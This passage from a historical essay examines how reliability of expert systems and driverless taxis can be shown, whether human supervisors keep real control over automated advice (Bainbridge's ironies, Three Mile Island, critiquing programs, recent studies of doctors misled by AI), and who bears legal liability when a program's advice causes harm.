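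That reasoning holds only if the failures are independent, and three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The designers of the Airbus A320 therefore used different types of flight computer with separately written software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how much this helps. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different students had evidently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

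Knowledge of a design can still reduce the number of trials that a sensible person would require, most convincingly for machines that control a few physical quantities and whose behaviour engineers understand well. Doyle denied that anyone had such knowledge of expert systems, and by Smith's argument, a proof would not supply it. The remaining evidence of competence was experience, which was available for systems that dealt with computer orders or stomach aches but not for those that dealt with nuclear attack.

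### Driverless taxis

Driving lies between these extremes and is a test case for both sides of the old argument. Thompson had listed buses among the machines he did not want working alone, and Moor had imagined cars that drove more safely than people. City streets are full of events that nobody can list in advance, but journeys are common, most mistakes harm only a few people, and engineers can correct the program afterwards.

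Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same statistics to driving in 2016. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they did no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and concluded that companies could not show this by test driving before they sold the cars.

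Companies put driverless cars on the road first and collected the evidence there. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. Its researchers compared its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Crashes causing serious injury or death were about 90 percent less frequent, and those causing any injury about 80 percent. In an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers.

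This is very good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and far better than anything for the programs of the 1980s. The evidence on deaths alone was still limited. At the human rate, 127 million miles would have led to only one or two deaths, and people had already died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The fleet drove about 31 million miles in three months that summer, and at that pace it would reach 275 million miles around the end of 2026.

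Moor's empirical approach holds up well, as does the narrower version of Thompson's argument, which applied only where nobody could correct a system's mistakes through use. Thompson's broader claim, that no special-purpose system should ever act alone, seems wrong for driverless taxis. Passengers have accepted them, though they lack general intelligence, because they have a long record on the streets where they operate.

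Systems still fail in the way Smith described. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the event as a side collision, for which the usual procedure was to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it did so. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the taxi business.

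In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off at least 19 times. Waymo changed the software, but more violations followed, and in December it issued a recall to correct the fault. No child was hurt. The cars' excellent average safety record had not shown the problem, which was discovered because school buses carry cameras.

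That same month a power failure cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they had handled many dark signals before. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Cars stood still at junctions until the company suspended the service.

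## Whether a human in the loop keeps control

Waymo employed remote staff because it did not want its cars to settle every doubtful case alone. Most designers of the 1980s went further and left every final decision to a person. If nobody could show that a program was competent, a doctor or an engineer could at least check its advice before acting on it. Such a check protects a patient only if the doctor can recognise bad advice in time and is willing to reject it.

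### The program as a consultant

Medical researchers usually compared an expert system to a consultant, a specialist whom a doctor asks about a difficult case while remaining in charge of the treatment. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about what they would want from such a program. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty members and local doctors who received the questionnaire but had not registered for the course.

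The physicians rated a list of features on a scale from -2 to 2, where a positive number meant that the feature was important.

| A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to the physician | 1.42 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
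| Become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

The physicians surveyed put explanation first among the 15 features and did not insist on perfect accuracy. On average, they accepted 5.5 of the eight computer uses described in the questionnaire, and they preferred programs that would assist them to programs that would take over part of their work. They did not generally expect consultation systems to weaken their judgement. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if the advice was very accurate.

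The sample came from around one medical school, and the doctors in private practice, for whom many of the programs were intended, were less optimistic than the academics. A more important limitation is that the survey measured what doctors wanted, and a doctor may like explanations without getting better at spotting mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. If the advice is wrong, a persuasive justification makes the doctor less likely to reject it.

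David Woods, a psychologist at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, doubted that these programs resembled consultants. In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, he observed that a specialist who joins a case usually takes over both the case and the responsibility for it. The typical expert system asked the questions, controlled the order in which it got the answers and produced a solution, but the user remained responsible for the outcome. Woods thought this left the user to collect data for the machine and filter out its bad solutions.

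He described the user's position as a double bind. A doctor who overrules the program and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why she ignored it, so she may stop overruling it altogether. Or she may find reasons to distrust it and reject all its advice. Either way, she has stopped judging the advice case by case.

### A button and a light

Thompson wanted people to stay in the loop, but he wrote that a person who only pushes a button in response to a light provides no useful supervision. He thought it was still an open question how to design a system in which a person supervises effectively.

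Woods agreed that researchers knew very little about how well people could filter another decision maker's solutions. He suggested measuring both how well a supervisor tells good solutions from bad ones and how much evidence she requires before rejecting one. A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose that a program is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The supervisor corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers, but she also replaces a fraction f of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are wrong in a fraction

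e(1 - c) + (1 - e)f

of cases. The first term is the bad advice she lets through, and the second is the good advice she spoils. She improves on the program alone only if

ec > (1 - e)f.

If a program is wrong in 5 percent of cases and its supervisor corrects 80 percent of its errors, she improves the results only if she changes fewer than about 4.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the program's error rate falls to 1 percent and she still corrects 80 percent of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.8 percent. A supervisor who was useful when the program was mediocre may therefore do more harm than good once it has improved, like the passengers in Moor's argument about overriding a computer.

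The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often unreasonable. A supervisor who delays a hundred harmless decisions may still be worth having if she prevents one fatal dose. The formula also treats her skill as fixed, although working with the machine may change it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation could erode that skill. She wrote mainly about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where a machine ran the process and an operator took over if something went wrong. Designers often automated a job because they considered operators unreliable. They then left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, with little thought about whether those tasks made a sensible job.

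One such task was taking over by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in one direction and then the other. Physical skills decline without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. If the readings swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own adjustments. She also usually takes over when something is already wrong and she needs more skill than usual.

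The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people retain knowledge of a process by applying it and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day worked partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of supervisors would not have that experience.

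Monitoring the machine was also difficult. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers could add an alarm, but then somebody had to notice if the alarm failed. Managers could make operators write down the readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

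Bainbridge's most serious objection was that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task, even for an operator who never gets bored. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore can't check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it considered human judgement inadequate for the task, so it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

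She still recommended automatic shutdown for plants that were cheap to shut down. Failures that developed within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she wanted operators to practise on simulators or control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. No simulator could reproduce a fault that nobody had thought of, so operators also had to practise solving unfamiliar problems. The most successful automated systems might need the most expensive training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

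Her evidence was somewhat mixed. In one study she cited, people detected faults better when they controlled a simple system by hand, but in a complicated cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, probably because it freed them to think. Automation can evidently help a person who is already busy and involved. Her argument is strongest when a rare emergency follows a long quiet period, as it would have for people supervising an automatic missile warning system.

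It applies less directly to a doctor using MYCIN, who examined patients and prescribed drugs every day, but it would apply more and more if she came to accept the program's choice every time. Woods quoted an engineer's complaint about a program for laying out integrated circuits, a job that designers also knew well. When the program left five wires unconnected, the designer had to finish the layout without knowing why the program had put everything else where it did, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

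### What the operators saw at Three Mile Island

Thompson cited Three Mile Island as evidence that engineers were far from successfully combining human intelligence with computers. The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the water cooling the reactor grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and the protection system shut the reactor down, as the designers had intended. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

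A light on the control panel that had come on when the valve opened now went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve's control was receiving power, so it went out when the system signaled the valve to close. No indicator on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

The operators also had a reason to think the reactor contained too much water. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally held water with a cushion of steam above it. That level was rising, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so water was rising towards it while steam replaced the water in the reactor. Emergency pumps had started automatically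 to replace the lost water, and within five minutes the operators sharply reduced the flow from these pumps.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, which was a good clue, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high readings there. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged. About half of it eventually melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

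The operators were attentive, but they reasoned from a misleading display and from training that did not fit the situation. The accident supports Bainbridge's claim that people have to handle the hardest cases with the least relevant experience. It also counts against relying on human judgement, because the automatic pumps were responding correctly until the operators intervened. But a person also corrected the mistake, and he had the advantage of not having already decided what the readings meant.

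American regulators responded partly by encouraging detailed written procedures. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear plant whose managers required staff to follow every procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could get into trouble for departing from a procedure, or for following one that turned out to be inadequate. They coped by quietly "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", in one worker's words. Bainbridge had already called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

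### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who had led much of the early work on artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, thought part of the solution was for programs to reason in steps that a person could follow and check. He called the range of such methods the "human window", and *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) has a chapter on it.

A program can fall outside the window by calculating too much or by storing too much. If it examines millions of possibilities for each decision, its reasoning is too long for anyone to check. Another program might hardly reason at all and look up each answer in an enormous table. People can't follow either method, even if every answer is correct.

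An example of the second kind comes from chess. In the late 1970s a computer at Bell Laboratories produced a table of the best move in every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. Chess players had considered this an easy win for the queen. When the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against the computer, he failed to win within the 50 moves allowed, and in a second attempt he won only on the 50th. The computer's defensive moves were perfect but looked wrong to experts, and the table contained no reasons for them. If such a table had controlled a reactor, the human supervisor could not have told a brilliant decision from a fault.

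In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie defined an expert system as a source of both advice and explanation, so a program that gave only advice did not qualify, however accurate it was. He also promoted methods for computers to work out rules from experts' decisions in sample cases, and he expected these methods to resemble the way people form concepts. Bainbridge similarly concluded that if an operator had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer needed to use methods and a speed that the operator could follow, even where other methods were technically more efficient.

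This is the best reply to her "impossible task", but restricting a program to what people can follow may make it less accurate, and a patient might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis. The loss of accuracy is easier to justify where a supervisor has time to use the explanation and a mistake would be serious. Some companies had less admirable reasons for hiding a program's reasoning. Woods had heard developers worry that competitors would learn from the explanations, or that technicians who became skilled by reading them would leave and start a rival business.

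MYCIN only partly met Michie's requirement, because it displayed its rules without the medical reasons for them. A readable step also helps only if the reader can tell when it does not fit the case.

### Technicians and a fault-finding program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, tested how technicians worked with an expert system when things did not go smoothly. The technicians used it to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program asked for observations and measurements, the technician made them and typed in the results, and the program eventually gave a diagnosis. It was designed on the assumption that the technician would supply the information and the program would do the reasoning.

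The sessions often left this path. Some instructions were vague enough for a technician to carry them out incorrectly, and a wrong entry could make the program look for a fault that did not exist. The program's knowledge also did not cover some situations. The program could not detect that it was on the wrong track, so recovery depended on the technician. Successful technicians formed their own idea of what might be wrong and used it to interpret the program's requests, notice when they stopped making sense and steer the program back. Technicians who passively followed the program's instructions were more likely to get stuck.

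Woods and colleagues later described this kind of cooperation as very brittle when complications arose. The experiment covered one program and one kind of equipment, so it can't show how common such breakdowns were elsewhere. But it undermines the assumption behind many expert systems that they would let less skilled people do a specialist's work. The program depended on the user's skill to recover from problems, but its question-and-answer format did little to encourage her to use that skill.

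### Programs that comment on the doctor's plan

Some medical researchers responded by having the doctor, rather than the program, propose a plan first. Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale University, built a program called ATTENDING in the early 1980s. The doctor described a patient and the planned operation, then entered her plan for the anaesthetic. The program compared the risks of her choices with those of the alternatives and printed a commentary in ordinary English.

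Choosing a muscle relaxant is the kind of problem a critiquing program dealt with. If a patient may have a full stomach, the fast-acting relaxant succinylcholine helps the anaesthetist protect the airway quickly. But it also raises the level of potassium in the blood, which can be dangerous for some patients with kidney failure. No option is ideal for a patient with both problems. The program can point out the risk the doctor has overlooked and still rate her plan as reasonable.

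Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, the cancer program, in a similar way in 1983. The original version recommended a treatment, and doctors who wanted something slightly different had to override it, which annoyed them. In the experimental version, the doctor entered her own plan first. The program worked out its own plan in the background, compared the two and commented only on differences that mattered medically.

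Critiquing deals with several of the earlier objections. Because the doctor has to make a decision before seeing the program's comments, she continues to practise and has her own decision to compare them with. She is also no longer limited to accepting or rejecting the machine's answer. But the method is little use to someone who has no idea what to do, and a doctor may still abandon a good plan because of a mistaken criticism.

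The program must also be selective. Hospitals later installed simple critics on a large scale, in prescribing systems that warn doctors when they order a risky drug or combination. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these systems in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the safety alerts. Many overrides were justified, because the alerts concerned small risks or ones the doctor had already considered. But a doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may dismiss the tenth from habit, which makes the arrangement close to Thompson's button and light.

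Randolph Miller, who helped build INTERNIST-1, also turned against the idea of a machine that delivered the answer. In 1990 he and Fred Masarie published an editorial on the demise of what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor who can't make a diagnosis gives the program all the facts and waits passively while it works out the answer. Miller and Masarie objected that the doctor knows much more about the patient than she can type into a computer, so she should guide the process and use the program for what it does well.

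INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference, reflected this view. It let a doctor look up the diseases associated with a finding, or explore how two findings might be related, without asking for a complete diagnosis. Miller's criticism is especially persuasive because his first program had been close to an oracle. However, his argument concerns programs that needed a person to describe the patient, and it becomes weaker when a machine can read the scans and records itself.

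### Doctors and wrong advice today

Recent experiments have measured how well people filter a machine's mistakes, which Woods said was unknown. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a large language model. One group received correct advice throughout, but the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the other group's cases. Although the doctors were free to ignore the advice, the second group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the first.

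The trial was small, and nobody would keep using a program that made serious mistakes in half its cases. Rarer mistakes might be no easier to catch, though, because doctors who had seen a program succeed many times would have less reason to check it.

Experience appears to help people catch a system's errors, but only up to a point. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. A hospital that relied on its radiologists to catch the system's errors would therefore have had much less protection than their unaided skill suggested.

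There is also some evidence that doctors lose skill, as Bainbridge predicted. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

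The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or a change in workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, though the result is the same for a patient examined without it. Hospitals could test both explanations by having doctors do some examinations unaided every week and tracking what they find, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators control their plant by hand for part of every shift.

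## Who would answer for a machine's decision

If a doctor accepts a program's wrong advice and the patient comes to harm, somebody has to answer for it by paying compensation, facing punishment or taking the blame. James Moor held that only people could do this, because a computer that is not a person can cause harm without being responsible for it. The IJCAI-85 panel on legal responsibility, which Margaret Boden introduced, discussed whether a machine might one day answer for itself. Lawyers had the more immediate problem of working out how courts would apply the existing rules to an expert system.

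### The doctor who followed the program

Suppose that in 1988 a hospital doctor uses an expert system to choose a patient's dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. The kidneys remove this drug from the body, and too much of it can permanently damage hearing. The patient has weak kidneys, but the program has no rule about kidney function and recommends the usual dose. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient goes deaf.

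In the United States, the patient could bring a tort claim, which seeks compensation for a wrongful injury. Frank (1988) explained in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* that for such a claim to succeed, the defendant must have fallen below the standard of care the law requires, and this failure must have caused the injury. The usual standard is negligence, which means failing to act as a reasonably prudent person would have.

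The doctor would be the easiest person to sue. A competent doctor knows that gentamicin is risky for someone with weak kidneys, so she was probably negligent whatever the program recommended. Frank thought she would gain nothing by blaming the program, because she would be admitting that she had let a computer practise medicine, which only licensed people may do. In his view, a profession that keeps its work for its own members must accept "complete responsibility for professional misjudgment".

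This reasoning assumes that the doctor could have known better. In December 1987, contributors to the RISKS Forum Digest (1987), which had also carried the argument over Star Wars, debated whether anyone could sue over an expert system's advice. William Brown described an imaginary emergency-room adviser that gives every doctor on the night shift the knowledge of twenty specialists. A doctor using it would have no time to check its advice and might not understand the specialty involved. Brown asked whether she should still be responsible for deciding whether to follow it. On Frank's reasoning she would be, although making her pay could hardly make her more careful about advice she could not judge.

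After compensating the patient, the doctor might sue the developer to recover what she paid. She would first have to show that the program was defective, and a wrong answer alone would not prove this, since the law allows doctors to make reasonable mistakes too. Frank expected courts to find it very hard to separate programming errors from legitimate errors of judgement. The missing kidney rule looks like a defect because any textbook on the drug mentions kidneys, but a rule that misjudged a borderline case might not count as one.

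She would also have to prove that the developer was negligent. A developer who had tested the program with reasonable care and warned users of its limits would probably win. Frank expected courts to demand more care from developers of shallow systems, such as MYCIN, because a program without a model of the disease was likely to be less reliable.

How much care is reasonable depends partly on its cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution for which

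B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that doctors consult the gentamicin program 20,000 times a year, that the missing rule deafens one patient in 10,000, and that each injury is worth $1 million. The expected loss is two injuries, or $2 million, a year. If a second specialist would review the rules for $50,000 and had only one chance in ten of noticing the gap, the review would still save an expected $200,000 in the first year. A developer who skipped it would be negligent by Hand's test.

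A developer would seldom know the probability of an error before selling the program, because measuring rare errors takes thousands of trials. Morgan (1992) argued in *Competence and responsibility in intelligent systems* that people needed ways to assess a system's competence before they could assign responsibility for its actions. A court could hardly say that a developer should have prevented an error if nobody could tell how often such errors happened.

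### Products, services and books

The patient could also sue the developer directly, and might then have an advantage over the doctor. American courts hold manufacturers and sellers strictly liable when a defective product injures a consumer. The consumer has to prove the defect and the injury, but not that anyone was careless. People who provide services are normally liable only for negligence. Frank explained that courts drew this line because they thought sellers of products could better spread the cost of injuries over many customers by raising the price, not because products are more dangerous.

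The doctor could not sue under strict liability, because she had only lost money and courts generally reserved it for physical injury and property damage. The patient had lost his hearing, so his claim would depend on whether the program was a product, which no court had yet decided for software in a tort case.

Frank and most other commentators thought the answer should depend on how closely the supplier worked with the customer. A developer who spent a year building the program with one hospital's specialists would be providing a service. If the developer then sold the finished program to 500 other hospitals with little further help, those sales would look more like sales of a product. If the same missing rule harmed patients at two hospitals, one patient could therefore be entitled to compensation while the other got nothing. This seems unfair to the patients, although it fits the original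 reason for strict liability, since a developer with 500 customers can spread the cost more easily.

Even under strict liability, the developer could argue that the doctor had caused the injury by prescribing the dose. Frank thought that a person's independent judgement would usually break the legal causal link between a program and an injury. The link would be much more direct in a factory where software controlled the machines and nobody checked its work. He expected an owner's liability to grow as the computer went from assisting people to acting as an "independent practitioner".

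A program that set the dose by itself would have simplified a patient's lawsuit in one respect, because the developer and the hospital could no longer have blamed the doctor. This gave developers a legal reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, even if she approved everything the program recommended or was poorly placed to judge its recommendations.

Some people in the 1987 discussion thought an expert system was "just like a book", so anyone who trusted it did so at their own risk. Bjorn Freeman-Benson of the University of Washington replied that a book is passive, while an expert system may offer advice unasked or act on someone's behalf, for example by steering a car. His reply is convincing for autonomous systems but hardly applies to the gentamicin program, which gave advice only when a doctor consulted it.

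William Swan argued that a consultation system can hide gaps that a reader would notice in a printed text. He had been using a new photocopier that displayed all its instructions on a screen. They guided him through several problems, but then a message told him to remove paper from the duplexor. He did not know what a duplexor was, and pressing the help button only produced the same message. Swan pointed out that he would have noticed if a printed manual had no entry for the duplexor. Similarly, a doctor can look through a chapter on gentamicin and see that it never mentions kidneys, but she cannot easily see that a rule is missing from a program.

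A federal appeal court considered the comparison in 1991, in the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. The judges refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because they did not want to discourage people from publishing ideas. They distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. The suggestion was not binding, since the case did not involve software. In 2024 the European Union settled the question for its members with a directive under which software counts as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

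### Sharing out the blame

In *Expert System Liability*, George Cole (1987), a California lawyer, answered a question about an imaginary investor, Joe, who had lost money in the October 1987 stock market crash after following a program's advice. Cole expected the injured person's lawyer to sue everybody involved because the law did not make clear who was liable. The potential defendants included the company that sold the program, the specialists who supplied its knowledge and the knowledge engineers who turned that knowledge into rules.

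Cole thought that the company probably could not shield a licensed professional completely from liability. The others might have to ask the company to cover their losses. A knowledge engineer's liability would depend on whether the mistake was an ordinary programming error or a flaw in the design. Cole was least sure about mistakes on the boundary between two people's work. For example, someone should have realised that an investment program needed rules about the mood of the market, but the specialists may have thought it would only do calculations.

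The kidney rule might have been left out in the same way. The specialist never mentioned kidneys because she assumed that any doctor would check them, and the engineer, who had no medical training, did not know to ask. Both behaved fairly reasonably. If the program counts as a service, the patient has to prove negligence. If the doctor on duty also had good reason to trust the program, the patient might get no compensation from anyone.

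Two earlier cases suggested how a court might treat advice from a computer. A statistical bureau's miscalculation left a Minnesota school underinsured before it burned down. In 1973 a court allowed a negligence claim against the bureau, although the school had no contract with it. But an insurance broker's similar claim against IBM failed in 1982, because IBM had sold equipment and software for processing information rather than the information itself. An expert system seems closer to the bureau's service, since people buy it for its conclusions. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, likewise thought courts might see such systems as bodies of knowledge and experience and not simply as passive software.

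Under the traditional rule, a defendant who was only slightly to blame could have to pay most of the damages. Dean Sutherland gave the example of a $10 million judgement against two defendants, one who is 99 percent responsible but has only $10,000, and another who is 1 percent responsible and has $1 billion. The second could have to pay $9,990,000. California voters had restricted the rule in 1986, but elsewhere it gave lawyers a strong reason to name a large computer company as a defendant.

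The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly. The machine could then fire the powerful beam it used for making X-rays without the metal target in place. George Bray wrote in the RISKS Forum Digest that relatives had sued everyone responsible, including the engineer who had added the editing feature. Bray was torn, because the software had clearly killed people, but he believed that much of the world's software had similar hidden faults.

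The Therac-25 lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided how to divide the blame. Although the machine was not an expert system, it was clearly a product. Its victims would therefore have had a good argument for strict liability. The gentamicin patient might not have that argument, even though software caused the harm in both cases.

Bundy and Clutterbuck wanted to make it easier to judge a developer's conduct. Their proposed code would have required sellers to describe a product's limits and the skill and knowledge its user needed. The seller of the gentamicin program would have had to state either that it did not take the kidneys into account or that only a doctor who knew the drug should use it. A seller who did not know about this omission would not have broken the code, because it required descriptions to be accurate only to the best of the seller's knowledge.

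Bundy and Clutterbuck's association of companies could expel a member and order it to pay compensation. They meant the association to deal with conduct that was unreasonable but legal, and suggested that governments might later give it more authority, including the right to license companies. A court might also presume a company at fault if it broke the code, as a British court may with a driver who breaks the Highway Code. That would have helped the doctor with her claim against the developer. But the person complaining had to make the case. Bundy and Clutterbuck considered this acceptable because most customers in 1985 were experts in artificial intelligence, although few patients would be.

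A doctor might also be blamed for ignoring a good program. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners provided radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. In 1974 Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye specialists liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a cheap glaucoma test, though specialists did not normally test patients under 40.

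If a program reliably caught dangerous doses and cost little to use, a patient could argue along the same lines that his doctor should have consulted it. This probably helps explain why the doctors Teach and Shortliffe surveyed disliked the idea that consultation systems might become the standard for acceptable practice. Patients could then sue a doctor for following bad advice or for disregarding good advice, and the doctor would have no reliable way to tell good advice from bad.

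### Putting the machine in the dock

No computer was a party to these cases. Robert Freitas's *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985) described the law of the time as treating robots as property, without rights or duties. In 1979 a one-ton robot made by Litton Industries killed a warehouse worker, and his family sued Litton and won $10 million. They had no reason to sue the robot, because it had no money to pay damages and could not have understood the verdict.

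Marshal Willick thought the law might change, and in his panel paper, *Constitutional Law and Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he considered the possibility that it would recognise computers as persons. In *AI Magazine* in 1983, he had examined how far the law had treated slaves, fetuses, the dead and the permanently unconscious as persons. According to Wein, in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992), Willick was looking for analogies that might apply to intelligent machines.

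The best precedent for making a computer legally responsible is probably the company. A company can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant, although nobody thinks it has feelings. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that a legal person is whatever the law gives rights and duties to, so lawmakers don't need to settle what a person really is. On this view, they could give duties to a computer. But a company has assets to pay its debts and directors who want to avoid losing money, and a computer would have neither unless people arranged for them.

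In *Fifth Generation Computer Crime Law* (1985), Jay Bloom Becker called criminal law the "shock absorber of social change". He expected it to handle the most troublesome results of artificial intelligence, which would mean redefining crimes against people, property, public morality and public order. He also thought the standards of guilt and the functions of punishment would have to change considerably. Lehman-Wilzig had already proposed four general categories of harmful behaviour by intelligent machines in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981).

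Becker was right that punishment would be a difficulty. People punish criminals partly to deter others, partly to prevent repeat offences and partly because criminals deserve it. Switching off or correcting a dangerous program would stop it from causing more harm, but engineers would do that anyway. Deterrence works only on someone who fears the penalty. Frank met the same problem when he asked whether a computer could be a witness. Courts require witnesses to promise to tell the truth, under threat of punishment for lying. Frank thought no existing machine could make such a promise, because none was capable of "voluntary moral choice". A person would therefore have to take responsibility for what a machine reported.

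In *Responsible Computers?* (1985), Yorick Wilks argued that, on one coherent philosophical position, people could already say that computers had human attributes. He discussed how blame and punishment might then apply to computers and how they might take on social obligations. But in a passage that Wein quotes, Wilks conceded that people could usually find a human behind the machine to blame, as they can with companies. He expected finding such a person to become harder over time.

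### Snapper's insurance and Bechtel's learning machines

Two philosophers writing in the October 1985 issue of *Metaphilosophy* took opposite views on moral responsibility. John Snapper was concerned with computers that make mistakes even when well designed and working properly. Bruce Sesnovich (1986), reviewing the issue in *Computer Ethics*, reports that Snapper asked whether lawmakers should make the machine itself liable for the harm it causes. Snapper accepted that computers could choose deliberately, but he followed Aristotle in thinking that moral responsibility also requires a certain attitude to one's choices, such as the ability to regret them. He thought computers lacked it.

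He nonetheless proposed making computers liable under civil but not criminal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* compare his scheme to a doctor's malpractice insurance. A policy attached to the computer would pay whatever a court ordered. If the computer made too many mistakes, the premium would rise, giving the people who paid it a reason to improve the machine.

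With the figures used earlier, the gentamicin program would cause $2 million of injuries in 20,000 consultations, so the insurance would have to cost at least $100 per consultation. Adding the kidney rule would remove most of that cost. An injured patient would be paid without having to show which of several people had been careless, or that any of them had been. This makes Snapper's proposal the most useful of the period for victims of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

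Calling the computer liable adds little to the scheme, though. A law could require the hospital or the developer to carry the same insurance and pay for the same injuries, and the effect on the premium would be the same. Calling the computer liable might even do harm if people thought it meant nobody else needed to find out what had gone wrong. Insurance can compensate a deaf patient while the manager who refused to pay for a second specialist stays in place.

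William Bechtel went further than Snapper. Sesnovich quotes him as saying that a computer embedded in an environment and able to adapt its responses would have "all those features of human beings" that people consider when holding one another responsible. Bechtel did not think this would excuse the computer's builders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that humans would "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility".

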